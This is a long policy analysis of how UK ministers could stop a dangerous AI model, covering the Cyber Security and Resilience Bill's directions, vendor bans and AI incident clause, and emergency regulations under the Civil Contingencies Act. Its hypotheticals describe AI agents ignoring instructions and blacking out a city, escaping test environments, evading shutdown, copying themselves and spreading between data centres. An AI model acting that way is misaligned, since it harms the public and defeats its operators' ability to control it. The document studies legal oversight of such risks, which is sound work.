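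The government also cited the limited reach of British law in September 2026, when it rejected calls for a stop power, which the press calls a "kill switch". Blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use it elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Nina Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. This is a good reason not to expect too much of a stop power, but a weaker reason for having none. Ministers could most easily stop an AI system that was doing harm from a data centre in Britain, but even then, under existing law, they would have to establish that there was an electricity emergency or rely on a strained reading of a law about telephone networks.

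## What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill adds

If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law, ministers will be able to order a power company to stop using a dangerous AI model without having to claim that the order is meant to save electricity. The bill covers the computer systems behind essential services, and the version the government introduced in November 2025 had no rules specific to AI. Ministers added two sets of amendments in 2026. The August set would let them ban a supplier's products from critical sectors, and a new clause tabled on 19 October concerns incidents involving AI. With no frontier AI bill expected soon, this was the nearest thing to AI legislation before Parliament in December 2026.

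### The 2018 rules

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which implemented an EU directive while Britain was still a member. The regulations cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, they also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. All of them must protect their systems in proportion to the risk and report serious incidents. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own sector. For example, Ofgem and the energy secretary jointly regulate electricity and gas, and the Information Commissioner's Office supervises the marketplaces, search engines and cloud services.

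An organisation falls under the rules because of the service it provides, whatever technology it uses. If an electricity network uses an AI agent to do part of its control room's work, the network is still responsible for the security of the systems the agent works on. The agent's developer doesn't take on duties under the rules just because the network bought its product.

It is less clear whether an AI developer could count as a regulated digital business in its own right. A company that rents out access to a model provides something much like cloud computing, but the bill's definition does not mention AI. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the definition, mainly to find out whether ministers thought it already included one. Their amendment is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*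 (2026), which also has the full text of the government's August changes.

### Data centres, IT contractors and critical suppliers

The bill extends regulation to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Any data centre that could train a frontier model is far above both thresholds. Ofcom was to oversee data centres jointly with the technology secretary, according to Comms Council UK (2026), but Burnham has since abolished that minister's department.

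Data centre operators would have to keep their sites secure and running. They would have no duty to check what their customers' AI systems were doing, so an operator could comply fully while a customer used its processors to attack somebody else.

The bill would also bring large and medium-sized managed service providers, the contractors that run other organisations' IT, under the rules. According to Westminster Brief, the minister told the Lords in July 2026 that these firms have deep access to their customers' systems. The bill also covers companies that control large flows of electricity to and from smart appliances.

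Critical suppliers are the new category that matters most for AI. A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if it supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and relies on computer systems to do so. The regulator would also have to conclude that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the organisation's essential service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

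Under the bill, a regulator could designate a supplier that serves only one essential operator. Lord Ravensdale, an independent peer, proposed an amendment to stop regulators designating a supplier solely on that basis, and to make them consider whether its failure would threaten several sectors at once. The amendment would have spared many small software firms from designation, but it would probably have made little difference to a leading AI company, which has customers in most sectors.

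### Reporting deadlines and penalties

A regulated organisation would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber-attacks, would receive both. Digital businesses, managed service providers and data centres would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what happened, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

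The bill already covers some near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Its definition of an incident includes events capable of having an adverse effect on a system, and the definition for data centres also includes incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, wanted to narrow both definitions, while another Conservative, Baroness Harding, wanted a separate duty to report every near miss within 72 hours. Harding's version would have given officials much more information about AI agents that almost did damage. It would also have overwhelmed regulators with reports, because her definition of a cyber threat covered any potential event that could harm a system.

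The government's August amendments were a smaller step. They require organisations to consider whether an incident has compromised any data relating to their service, not just data about its users. For an electricity network, this would include engineering data that an attacker could use to plan a blackout.

These duties fall on the organisation running the service. If an AI agent breaks out of a developer's test environment without touching a regulated system, nobody would have to report it, so the bill would close only part of the gap in incident reporting that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified.

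The bill would set maximum fines of £10 million or 2% of global turnover for lesser breaches and £17 million or 4% for serious ones, whichever is higher in each case, according to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* (2026). An organisation that disobeyed a national security direction could be fined up to 10% of its global turnover.

### Directions on national security grounds

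Clause 43 lets a minister direct an organisation to do or stop doing something when a compromise or threatened compromise of its systems creates a risk to national security. The direction must be necessary and proportionate.

The government told a Commons committee in February that the power would not depend on who was behind the threat, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). This is useful in an AI emergency, because officials could act before they knew whether a hostile state, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent was interfering with the grid. The definition of a compromise is also broad and includes "anything that compromises the security, availability, functionality or reliability of the system", so an agent that was allowed on the system but wrecked it could qualify.

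The August amendments would extend clause 43 beyond the organisations the bill regulates. Ministers could make regulations adding anyone who carries on an essential activity, or who supplies goods or services without which that activity would be at risk. An activity is essential if the minister considers it essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. In July Narayan wrote to MPs to explain why the bill left out the food sector, but the amendments would allow ministers to make supermarkets subject to national security directions without another Act.

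A further amendment lets the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster use these powers. The bill has to name the post because its holder, usually the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, is not legally a Secretary of State. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, so the minister who received its warning could also sign the direction.

### Banning a supplier's products

Baroness Lloyd tabled the August amendments for the government. The most important creates vendor-related directions, which resemble the power behind the Huawei ban but cover any critical sector.

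The minister must first make regulations naming the organisations, or kinds of organisation, that can receive these directions. The minister can then direct one of them if its use of another company's goods, services or facilities creates, or could create, a risk to national security. Those goods, services or facilities must have some connection with the systems behind an essential activity. As with clause 43, the direction must be necessary and proportionate.

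The direction can forbid the organisation to use or install a product, or require it to remove, disable or modify one. It can also require the organisation to provide information and to appoint a security expert whom the minister has approved. The organisation gets a reasonable period to do anything the direction requires, such as replacing equipment. The amendment provides no such period for a prohibition, so a ban on using a product could take effect as soon as the direction did.

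The supplier can be based anywhere and provide its service from outside the United Kingdom. The amendment does not mention AI, but the phrase "goods, services or facilities" is wide enough to include access to a model. The phrase probably covers open-weight models too, so a minister could order a water company to delete one it had downloaded.

The power has two large limits as a response to a dangerous model. Ministers can use it only when there is a risk to national security, and an attack on the grid would easily qualify but an unreliable medical chatbot probably would not. It also binds only the organisations using the model, so a developer whose model ministers had banned from every power station could still sell it to everyone else in the country and train its successor.

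Ministers could also require organisations to refer certain purchases to them in advance. Ministers could select these purchases by the type or value of the transaction, its importance to the essential activity, or the identity of the supplier. For example, they might make electricity networks refer every contract for AI agents in control rooms. This is the closest the August amendments come to a check before use, but officials would examine a contract with one customer, and the developer would not have to submit its model to AISI.

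### Secret directions

Before giving a vendor-related direction, the minister must consult the organisation and the supplier as far as is reasonably practicable, unless this would be against the interests of national security. The minister can also withhold the reasons for the direction, even from the organisation that must obey it, and forbid the organisation to reveal that the direction exists.

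In the most secret cases, a supplier could lose its British customers without finding out why, and it could hardly ask a court to review a decision it did not know about. The minister must consider the secrecy necessary and proportionate, but nobody outside government has to approve it. By contrast, a judicial commissioner must approve a national security notice under the Investigatory Powers Act.

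Some secrecy is justified. If ministers announced that every hospital had to remove a product because of a particular weakness, attackers would know to look for it in hospitals that had not yet done so. A company might also hide evidence if it knew that officials were investigating it. Neither reason lasts for ever, but the amendments do not set a date by which a secret direction must become public.

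The government would normally have to publish a notice naming the organisation and summarising the direction, but it could leave out anything that might damage national security or unreasonably harm anyone's commercial interests. Ministers would also report to Parliament each year on the number of directions and the sectors involved. The report would not have to name any supplier, so MPs could not judge from it whether ministers were using the power well.

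### How AI entered the bill

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, identified a gap in the bill in written evidence to Parliament in January, nine months before the government's October clause. It argued that the bill measured an incident only by its effects, such as how many users were affected and how long the disruption lasted. An AI system can fail in a new way and do little damage the first time. The operator would record a minor fault, and the same model might then fail in the same way somewhere more important.

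PauseAI wanted organisations to report new kinds of AI failure, including those they had prevented. It also wanted the National Cyber Security Centre to send AISI technical details of AI incidents within 72 hours, because the bill gave AISI no incident data. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that on 5 February the Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, moved an amendment in PauseAI's exact words. The amendment was not added to the bill. MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported that senior parliamentarians were also dissatisfied with the bill's treatment of AI.

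When peers examined the bill in September, Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding went much further, proposing "red lines" for AI services covered by the rules. AISI would have to approve a service before anyone could offer it in the United Kingdom, and the developer would have to show that the service could not, for example, evade shutdown, copy itself without permission or help terrorists attack critical infrastructure. By making pre-release testing compulsory, the amendment would have gone a long way towards the law Labour promised.

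It would also have been very hard to comply with. Testers can rarely prove that a model is incapable of doing something dangerous, because a better prompt or an added tool may bring the ability out later. If AISI read the test strictly, it might have had to refuse almost every frontier model.

Clement-Jones proposed a more workable version, in which AISI would set safety standards for frontier systems, inspect them and order remedies, but only where a system's abilities posed a material risk to essential services. In a separate amendment, peers proposed a power to halt data centres and AI systems.

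None of the government's August amendments mentioned AI or AISI. By early September, however, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could address loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop it. He mentioned near-miss reporting, ways to reduce AI risks across organisations, and proper investigation of AI incidents. The government tabled its clause a week later.

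### Two readings of the October clause

Smith reads the clause as giving the government a very broad power over AI companies anywhere in the world. She says the government could inspect them, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. If she is right, Britain would have its first legal power to make a developer test a model.

The government described a more modest aim. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. On this reading, the clause is mainly for investigating incidents and concerns AI only where it affects the services the bill protects.

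Smith's explanation of how a developer comes within the clause supports part of the government's case. She writes that if an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both fall within the bill as a critical supplier. A developer in California would therefore come under the bill because of what it supplied to an essential service in Britain. "Anywhere in the world" fairly describes where the company can be, but leaves out the British connection it needs.

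But that connection is a weak limit for the biggest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to so many businesses that a regulator could probably link each of them to an essential service. Investigators who examine a model because it failed at a power company will also learn how it behaves for everyone else who uses it, and a developer that corrects the fault will usually do so for all its customers.

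The narrow reading is more convincing for unreleased models. Such a model supplies no essential service and has caused no incident at one, so the clause gives ministers little basis for demanding it. They might argue that a developer already designated as a critical supplier should also submit its next model. Whether they could require this depends on the secondary legislation, where the government intends to settle much of the detail after consulting the industry.

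The rules will also have to define an AI incident. If an AI agent deletes an electricity network's control software, that is plainly a cyber incident. If it follows the network's security rules but gives engineers advice that causes a blackout, it has failed without compromising any computer system in the usual sense. Narayan's statement covered both cyber and loss-of-control risks, but Telecompaper's summary of the clause refers only to AI cyber security incidents.

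The same problem arises with near misses. A company that had to report every time an AI agent ignored an instruction might send thousands of reports a week, most of them trivial. If it had to report only when the agent almost interrupted the service, AISI would miss the early, harmless failures that PauseAI wanted it to see.

### A foreign model at an energy company

Suppose a British electricity network operator with two million customers buys access to an American company's model. It uses the model to answer customers' emails and help engineers reroute power around faults.

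The network is an operator of an essential service because the 2018 rules apply to electricity networks that could disrupt supply to more than 250,000 consumers. It would have to manage the risks of connecting the model to its control systems.

The case for designating the developer as a critical supplier depends on how the network uses the model. If the email service fails, customers will complain but still have power, so a regulator would have no good reason to designate the developer. The case is much stronger if engineers rely on the model to reroute power, although the regulator would still have to ask whether they could do so without it.

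How the network obtained the model also matters. If it bought access through a cloud company, the cloud company is the direct supplier and the developer is an indirect one. If engineers downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own machines, the developer's systems could fail completely without affecting the network. Smith believes the bill could also cover the developer of an open-weight model, but such a developer is a poor fit for the ordinary definition of a critical supplier.

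Now suppose the model, working as an agent, ignores its instructions and disconnects a city. The network operator would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours. If the incident threatened national security, a minister could use clause 43 to order the operator to isolate the affected systems, or a vendor-related direction to make it remove the model. The developer being American would not affect either order.

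The October clause would matter most when officials tried to find out what had gone wrong. The network has its own records, but only the developer can examine the model's internal workings or say whether other customers have seen the same behaviour. AISI currently has to ask for this help, but the government could demand it if Smith is right about the clause.

A developer might still refuse, and a regulator would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Britain. Ministers would be wrong to ban the model from critical sectors merely to punish the refusal, because they can give a vendor-related direction only to deal with a risk to national security. But if the refusal left officials unable to rule out another blackout, ministers would have a legitimate reason for a ban. The big developers have offices and customers in Britain, so most would probably cooperate well before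 then.

A bakery using the same model would be unaffected, unless the developer changed or withdrew the product for everyone.

### A week's notice

MPs completed their main work on the bill on 16 June and sent it to the Lords without either set of government amendments. According to the Labour MP Valerie Vaz's account of the debate, they also rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a proposal to make the government publish a strategy on its dependence on foreign technology. Ten weeks later, ministers asked for the power to ban foreign suppliers.

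The August amendments appeared during Parliament's summer break, about a week before the Lords committee began work on the bill on 1 September. Two other Lords committees, which examine the constitutional effects of bills and the powers they give ministers, had already reported in July, according to Parliament's list of the bill's papers. On 25 August the government published a further memorandum justifying the new powers, leaving peers seven days to read it.

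Peers also had a week to consider the October clause. Smith complained that the government had tabled it quietly, at the last stage when substantial changes were possible, and that the debate on Monday 26 October would probably be the only real chance to examine it. MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, but they had to deal with all the changes to the bill together. They also could not take evidence from the companies affected, which a committee had been able to do at the start of the year.

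The government replied that AI was advancing quickly and that consultation would follow. Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Industry will also be able to comment on the secondary legislation.

Such consultation comes after Parliament has granted the power, though it can improve the rules and may be the right way to settle technical matters such as the definition of a near miss. The appeal to urgency is also weaker than it looks, because ministers had a draft rule on AI incidents in February. They could have tabled their own version then for MPs to examine line by line.

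More time did improve another part of the bill. In the summer, peers from several parties objected that regulators could share sensitive information with countries that did not guarantee a fair trial. In the autumn, the government limited international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which links Britain with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

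### After Royal Assent

On 6 December the bill was close to becoming law. MPs had sent their own amendments back to the Lords, who were due to consider them on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. If peers agreed to all of them, the bill would need only Royal Assent; otherwise it would go back and forth until both Houses accepted the same text. Burnham had also promised an amendment on whether the rules should cover government services.

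The bill would take effect in phases, and many of its measures would need secondary legislation, according to ADS Group's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*. Royal Assent would therefore not bring all the powers into use. For the vendor power, the August amendments allow for the possibility that the power to make regulations will start before the power to give directions.

| Power | What ministers would still need after Royal Assent | How soon they could use it |
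|---|---|---|
| Clause 43 direction to an organisation the bill already regulates | The clause to be in force | Soonest, possibly within days |
| Clause 43 direction to anyone else | Regulations naming the recipient or its type | Days, using the urgent procedure |
| Vendor-related direction | Regulations naming the recipient or its type, even if the bill already regulates it | Days, using the urgent procedure |
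| Compulsory referral of purchases | Consultation, then regulations approved by both Houses | Months |
| AI incident powers | Consultation with industry, then secondary legislation | Probably months |

Under the urgent procedure, the minister makes the regulations before asking Parliament to approve them. As under the Energy Act, they lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approve them. The lapse does not undo anything the minister has already done under the regulations, and the minister can make new ones. A minister could therefore order power companies to remove a model in early August, and the order could stay in force even if Parliament refused to approve the regulations in September.

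## Making emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

The cyber bill would let ministers act against a dangerous AI model mainly through the organisations that use it in critical sectors. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has no such limit. It lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has voted on them and can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers could use them to order a company to switch off a model, send AISI's scientists into its offices and make refusal a crime. They would first have to meet a series of legal tests, which no government has ever tried to do.

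### What counts as an emergency

Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security.

A threat to human welfare counts only if it involves, causes or may cause at least one of these harms:

- deaths
- people falling ill or being hurt
- people losing their homes
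- damaged property
- disrupted supplies of food, water, fuel, energy or money
- disrupted communications
- disrupted transport
- disrupted health services

Damage to the environment has to involve biological, chemical or radioactive contamination, or harm to plant or animal life.

The national security part of the definition covers only war, including armed conflict, and terrorism. The Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism as action, or the threat of it, meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. This would cover a group that used an AI model to black out a city for such a cause. Ministers would have to treat a loss-of-control incident, such as an AI agent causing the same blackout by ignoring its instructions, as a threat to human welfare or the environment, because it would be neither war nor terrorism.

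Most serious incidents would pass that test, because the Act lists harms without restricting their causes. A law from 2004 can therefore cover an AI system attacking hospitals or payment networks. But if an AI agent copied an intelligence agency's secret files to servers abroad, ministers would have to show that the leak put lives at risk or threatened another listed harm, even though the damage to national security might be immense. They would have similar trouble if an agent wiped the tax authority's records. Once there is an emergency, regulations can protect banks, Parliament and public services, but disrupting them "does not necessarily constitute an emergency", according to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), the official commentary on the Act.

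The threat must also affect a large enough area. Part 1 of the Act, which makes councils and emergency services plan for disasters, covers serious damage in any "place". But Part 2, which governs emergency regulations, requires a threat to the whole UK, to England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, or to one of nine English regions, so an incident at one hospital would rarely qualify. The cause can be anywhere in the world, so a model running in Texas could cause an emergency in the UK.

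Ministers can add to the list of disruptions by order if both Houses first approve a draft. They could add the disruption of cloud computing, for example, but would need to do so before the emergency. They could not add loss of control itself, because the power covers only the disruption of a supply, system, facility or service.

### A dangerous model before its release

The first condition for making regulations, in section 21, is that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". A dangerous model that is still on its developer's servers and has hurt nobody may not meet this condition.

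Ministers could argue that an emergency already exists if a developer intends to sell a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Act requires only a situation that threatens serious damage and "may cause" harm.

The developer would reply that a model with a dangerous ability does not necessarily pose a threat, because the developer might still fix it, restrict it to approved users or decide not to release it. If the ability to cause harm were enough, every laboratory that stores a dangerous virus would count as a permanent national emergency. This argument is hard to answer, and a court would probably want evidence that harm was likely soon.

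Whether ministers could argue that an emergency was "about to occur" would therefore depend largely on the developer's plans. They would have a good case if the company had said it would release the model within days and refused to postpone, and a better one if it planned to publish the model's parameters, because nobody could recall them afterwards. They would also have a good case if thieves had stolen a copy. If the company was still training the model and had set no release date, the case would be weak, however alarming AISI's findings were. No court has interpreted "about to occur" in this Act, so the government's lawyers could offer only an opinion.

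Ministers have to be "satisfied" that the conditions are met. They don't have to be right, but a judge could overturn a conclusion that no reasonable minister could have reached on the evidence. So ministers would want AISI's test results in writing, and AISI would have results only if the developer had let it test the model.

### Necessity, urgency and the other Acts

Emergency regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency, and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers must also consider their existing powers, but they can use regulations to do something the law already provides for if relying on that law would risk serious delay, finding out whether it applies would take too long, or it "might be insufficiently effective". A delay is serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it.

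Officials therefore need a reason for thinking that each of the other Acts might not work, but they don't have to try them first. For the Communications Act, the reason could be that nobody knows whether section 132 applies to an AI developer, and a court might take weeks to decide. For the Energy Act, they could say that ministers took four days to get its reserve powers working in 2000.

The *Explanatory Notes* describe a presumption that the government will not make emergency regulations where existing law is adequate. No existing Act clearly lets a minister order a developer to withdraw a model, so a court would have little basis for finding existing law adequate. Ministers have therefore made Part 2 easier to use against a frontier model by declining to pass a frontier AI bill. The cyber bill will make it slightly harder, because ministers will have to explain why a direction to a power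 company or a hospital would not be enough.

Government guidance sets a stricter test for using emergency powers than the Act does. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* says that Cabinet Office guidance reserves the Act for a "catastrophic emergency", such as a major natural disaster or an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and even then only as a last resort. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) tells planners at every level not to assume that emergency powers will be available. The Scottish Government likewise warns that their use is not guaranteed.

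The guidance isn't law, so ministers could depart from it, but a company that challenged them would certainly quote it. It also matters before any emergency, because an official whose plan for an AI incident relied on Part 2 would be ignoring the government's own advice.

### Who makes the regulations

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. The Act defines senior ministers as the prime minister, the Secretaries of State and the commissioners of the Treasury.

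The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, is not on that list. The *Explanatory Notes* named the home secretary as the expected lead, because the Home Office was responsible for domestic resilience in 2004. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says the department's COBR Directorate now runs the national resilience system. AISI is also in the Cabinet Office. Unless the government amends the Act, as it is amending the cyber bill, the department that knows most about an AI emergency will need the prime minister or a Secretary of State from another department to sign the regulations.

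The regulations must open with a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the conditions are met, that every provision is appropriate and proportionate, and that the regulations respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. A minister who signs alone must add that there was no time for an Order in Council. Under the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which this Act replaced, the monarch proclaimed a state of emergency instead. The statement is more useful to someone challenging the regulations, because it commits the government to particular reasons that a court can test.

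The government also has to lay the regulations before Parliament, so it could not keep them secret as it could with a direction under the cyber bill.

### What the regulations could do

Emergency regulations can make any provision that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could make, if the minister is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lists many examples, several of which would suit an AI emergency.

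Ministers could prohibit "other specified activities", which could include running a named model, training its successor or sending copies of it abroad. They could requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, which would let them take over a data centre or seize its servers. They could also have property destroyed, including the hardware holding a model and probably the model itself.

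The regulations can give powers to anyone they name, including the power to give spoken orders. For a month, AISI could have the right to enter a developer's premises, demand its logs and test its models. A frontier AI Act might have given it much of this permanently. With this power, a scientist who discovered that an agent had spread to a second data centre could telephone the operator with a binding order to shut it down.

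The regulations can also change or suspend other Acts. If a company said that data protection law prevented it from handing over users' conversations with a chatbot, ministers could suspend the relevant provision. They could also suspend an electricity network's duty to supply its customers if that duty prevented the network from disconnecting one of them.

Emergency regulations must specify which parts of the United Kingdom they apply to. They could stop a foreign developer from serving customers in England and order British internet companies to block its service, but officials could not enter its data centre in Texas.

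### What they may not do

Emergency regulations may not impose military service, ban strikes or change criminal trial procedure. They also may not amend Part 2 of the Act or the Human Rights Act 1998. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the government's legislative drafters advised that the regulations could not make substantive changes to other laws of constitutional importance.

These limits would not hinder ministers much in an AI emergency, but the cap on penalties might. The regulations can create only minor offences, for breaching the regulations or obstructing the people who enforce them. Magistrates would try these offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and sheriffs would try them in Scotland. The maximum sentence is three months in prison or a level 5 fine on the standard scale, which has been unlimited in England and Wales since 2015 but is £5,000 in Scotland and Northern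 Ireland.

A £5,000 fine in Scotland or Northern Ireland would be trivial to a frontier developer, which might earn that much in less than a minute. In England, magistrates could in principle fine the company millions, but only after a trial, by which time the emergency would probably be over. By comparison, an organisation that disobeyed a national security direction under the cyber bill could be fined 10% of its worldwide turnover.

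A three-month prison sentence for breaching emergency regulations would worry a data centre manager in Britain far more than a chief executive in the United States. The extradition treaty between the two countries generally covers only offences that carry at least a year in prison in both, so Britain could not have an American executive extradited for this offence.

Ministers would have better ways to put pressure on a company. They could ask the High Court for an injunction ordering it to comply. A company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court, for which a judge can impose an unlimited fine and send individuals to prison for up to two years. The Act's limit on penalties probably wouldn't apply, since the regulations would not have created the offence of contempt. Ministers might also try to create large civil penalties, which the Act does not mention, but a judge could see this as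 a way round the limit Parliament set.

The government could often act against a model running in Britain without relying on penalties. If a manager refused to switch off the servers, the regulations could let officials do it themselves. The low penalties matter most when the government needs something only the company has, such as an explanation of how its model behaves or an engineer who knows how to stop it safely.

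### A calendar, from day 0 to day 58

The example below assumes that a minister makes regulations on Monday 2 August 2027, during Parliament's summer break, and lays them before Parliament the next day. Under the Act, the 30 days include the day the minister makes the regulations, so they expire at the end of day 29.

| Day | Date in 2027 | What happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 2 August | The minister makes the regulations, which can take effect at once | Ministers have only their existing powers |
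| 1 | Tuesday 3 August | The minister lays them before Parliament | A long delay would breach the duty to lay them as soon as is reasonably practicable |
| 4 | Friday 6 August | Last day for both Houses to return from their break | The government would be in difficulty, since both Houses must vote by day 7 |
| 7 | Monday 9 August | Last day for both Houses to approve the regulations | The regulations lapse that night |
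| 29 | Tuesday 31 August | Last day of the regulations; the minister makes and lays a new set | Ministers lose the powers that night |
| 35 | Monday 6 September | Last day for both Houses to approve the new set | The new set lapses that night |
| 58 | Wednesday 29 September | Last day of the new set | Ministers need a third set, or an Act |

The Speakers of the two Houses must arrange the recall, and the King summons Parliament if it is between sessions. The Energy Act imposes no such duty, and ministers using it in 2000 could have gone ten weeks without a vote, compared with little more than a week under the Civil Contingencies Act.

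If both Houses agree, they can also end the regulations early or amend them, though Parliament can rarely amend other secondary legislation. They might, for example, keep a ban on one model but remove a power to seize a company's offices. Either House can end the regulations on its own by refusing to approve them in the first week. The Commons cannot override the Lords on this, as it eventually can on a bill.

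Ministers can make new regulations as often as they like, provided the conditions are still met and Parliament approves each set. When regulations lapse, anything done under them remains lawful. A company could then restart a model it had switched off, but could not recover one that officials had destroyed.

The Act does not provide for a general election, when Parliament is dissolved for about five weeks. The seven-day limit for a vote starts when ministers lay the regulations before Parliament. With no Parliament sitting, the regulations could perhaps last the full 30 days without a vote. In *Civil Contingencies Act*, the legal blogger obiterj (2020) notes that the Act also does not consider what happens if Parliament cannot meet.

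### Courts and the devolved governments

A court can strike down emergency regulations that breach human rights, even if they amend an Act. If an Act breaches those rights, a court can only declare the breach, and the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. The government's 2003 draft of the Civil Contingencies Bill would have given emergency regulations the same protection as an Act, but ministers dropped this before the bill became law.

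The Act allows confiscation without compensation, but the European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property as well as individuals', and it normally requires the state to pay when it takes something outright. If officials deleted a developer's model, the developer could claim its value, which might be billions of pounds. Ministers would face much less risk of such a claim if they ordered the developer to store the model offline instead.

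A company could also seek judicial review on the grounds that there was no emergency, that an existing law would have been enough or that the order went further than it needed to. Ministers who make the regulations must have regard to the importance of letting the courts and Parliament examine them. Judges would probably defer to ministers on how dangerous an AI system was, especially in the first days. They would be less inclined to defer if ministers had shut down every model in the country to stop one.

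Before making regulations that affect Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, a senior minister has to consult the Scottish ministers, the Welsh assembly (now the Senedd) or Northern Ireland's first and deputy first ministers. The minister doesn't need their consent and can skip the consultation if there is no time. Failing to consult would not make the regulations invalid.

The Act also requires ministers to appoint a coordinator for each English region and each of the other three nations that the regulations cover. Regulations covering the whole United Kingdom would require 12. This makes sense for floods, when somebody has to direct local councils and rescue services. The coordinators would have much less to do if the emergency was a model in one data centre, unless the model had also cut off the country's power.

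### Why ministers did not use it for COVID-19

According to the Cabinet Office, no government had used Part 2 by July 2026. Governments used the 1920 Act much more readily. Edward Heath's government declared five states of emergency between 1970 and 1973, all over industrial disputes. The Cabinet Office says governments now prefer sector-specific laws, which Parliament has already examined and the people who have to use them know.

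Ministers did not use Part 2 in the 2020 pandemic, although it was the obvious occasion to do so. The pandemic threatened lives and health services, both on the Act's list of harms, and Parliament had expressly considered pandemic influenza when it debated the bill, as Andrew Blick and Clive Walker point out in the Law Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation*. Ministers instead imposed the English lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 for other measures.

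The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) collected ministers' explanations for not using the Act against COVID-19. Michael Gove, then the minister for the Cabinet Office, said the Act was meant for an "unexpected bolt from the blue", whereas COVID-19 was a developing threat. Lord Bethell, a health minister, told the committee that the government would have run a severe risk of losing in court if it had used the Act, because it had known the pandemic was coming. In March 2021 he told the Lords that the Act would have needed amending before anyone could use it.

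Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, thought that Gove's argument did not "stack up" against either the Act or its guidance. The Act's text supports her, because its conditions do not require an emergency to be unforeseen. They allow ministers to act when one is "about to occur", which can be known only if someone foresees it.

Two former Supreme Court judges, Lady Hale and Lord Sumption, pointed to a better legal reason. Ministers already had powers over infectious disease in the 1984 Act, and the presumption in favour of existing law made it risky to use the Civil Contingencies Act instead. Devolution may have been another reason, since the Civil Contingencies Act would have let UK ministers make rules for the whole country.

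Some critics suspected that ministers wanted to avoid scrutiny, a possibility Lent (2020) raised in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*. Blick and Walker noted that a minister, Penny Mordaunt, had dismissed the 30-day limit as too short. Ministers made 86 sets of COVID-19 regulations under the 1984 Act's urgent procedure. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, they would have had to remake each set every 30 days to keep it in force, a real practical problem in a pandemic lasting two years. But the House of Lords Constitution Committee pointed out that ministers could have used the Act for the first few weeks while Parliament passed better legislation. Moosavian, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, was more severe, calling the Act the most suitable of the available laws and the least used.

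### An emergency that ministers can see coming

If Gove was right, ministers could hardly ever use Part 2 against AI, because few dangers have come with so many warnings. The House of Lords Library quotes the director general of MI5 on future risks from autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published in September 2025 on how well Britain was prepared for AI security incidents. The government's resilience plan named AI among the country's longer-term challenges in July 2026, and AISI's letter to Burnham followed in November. A developer's barrister could cite these warnings in court, along with the business secretary's rejection of a testing law a week after AISI's letter, to argue that the government could not claim to be surprised.

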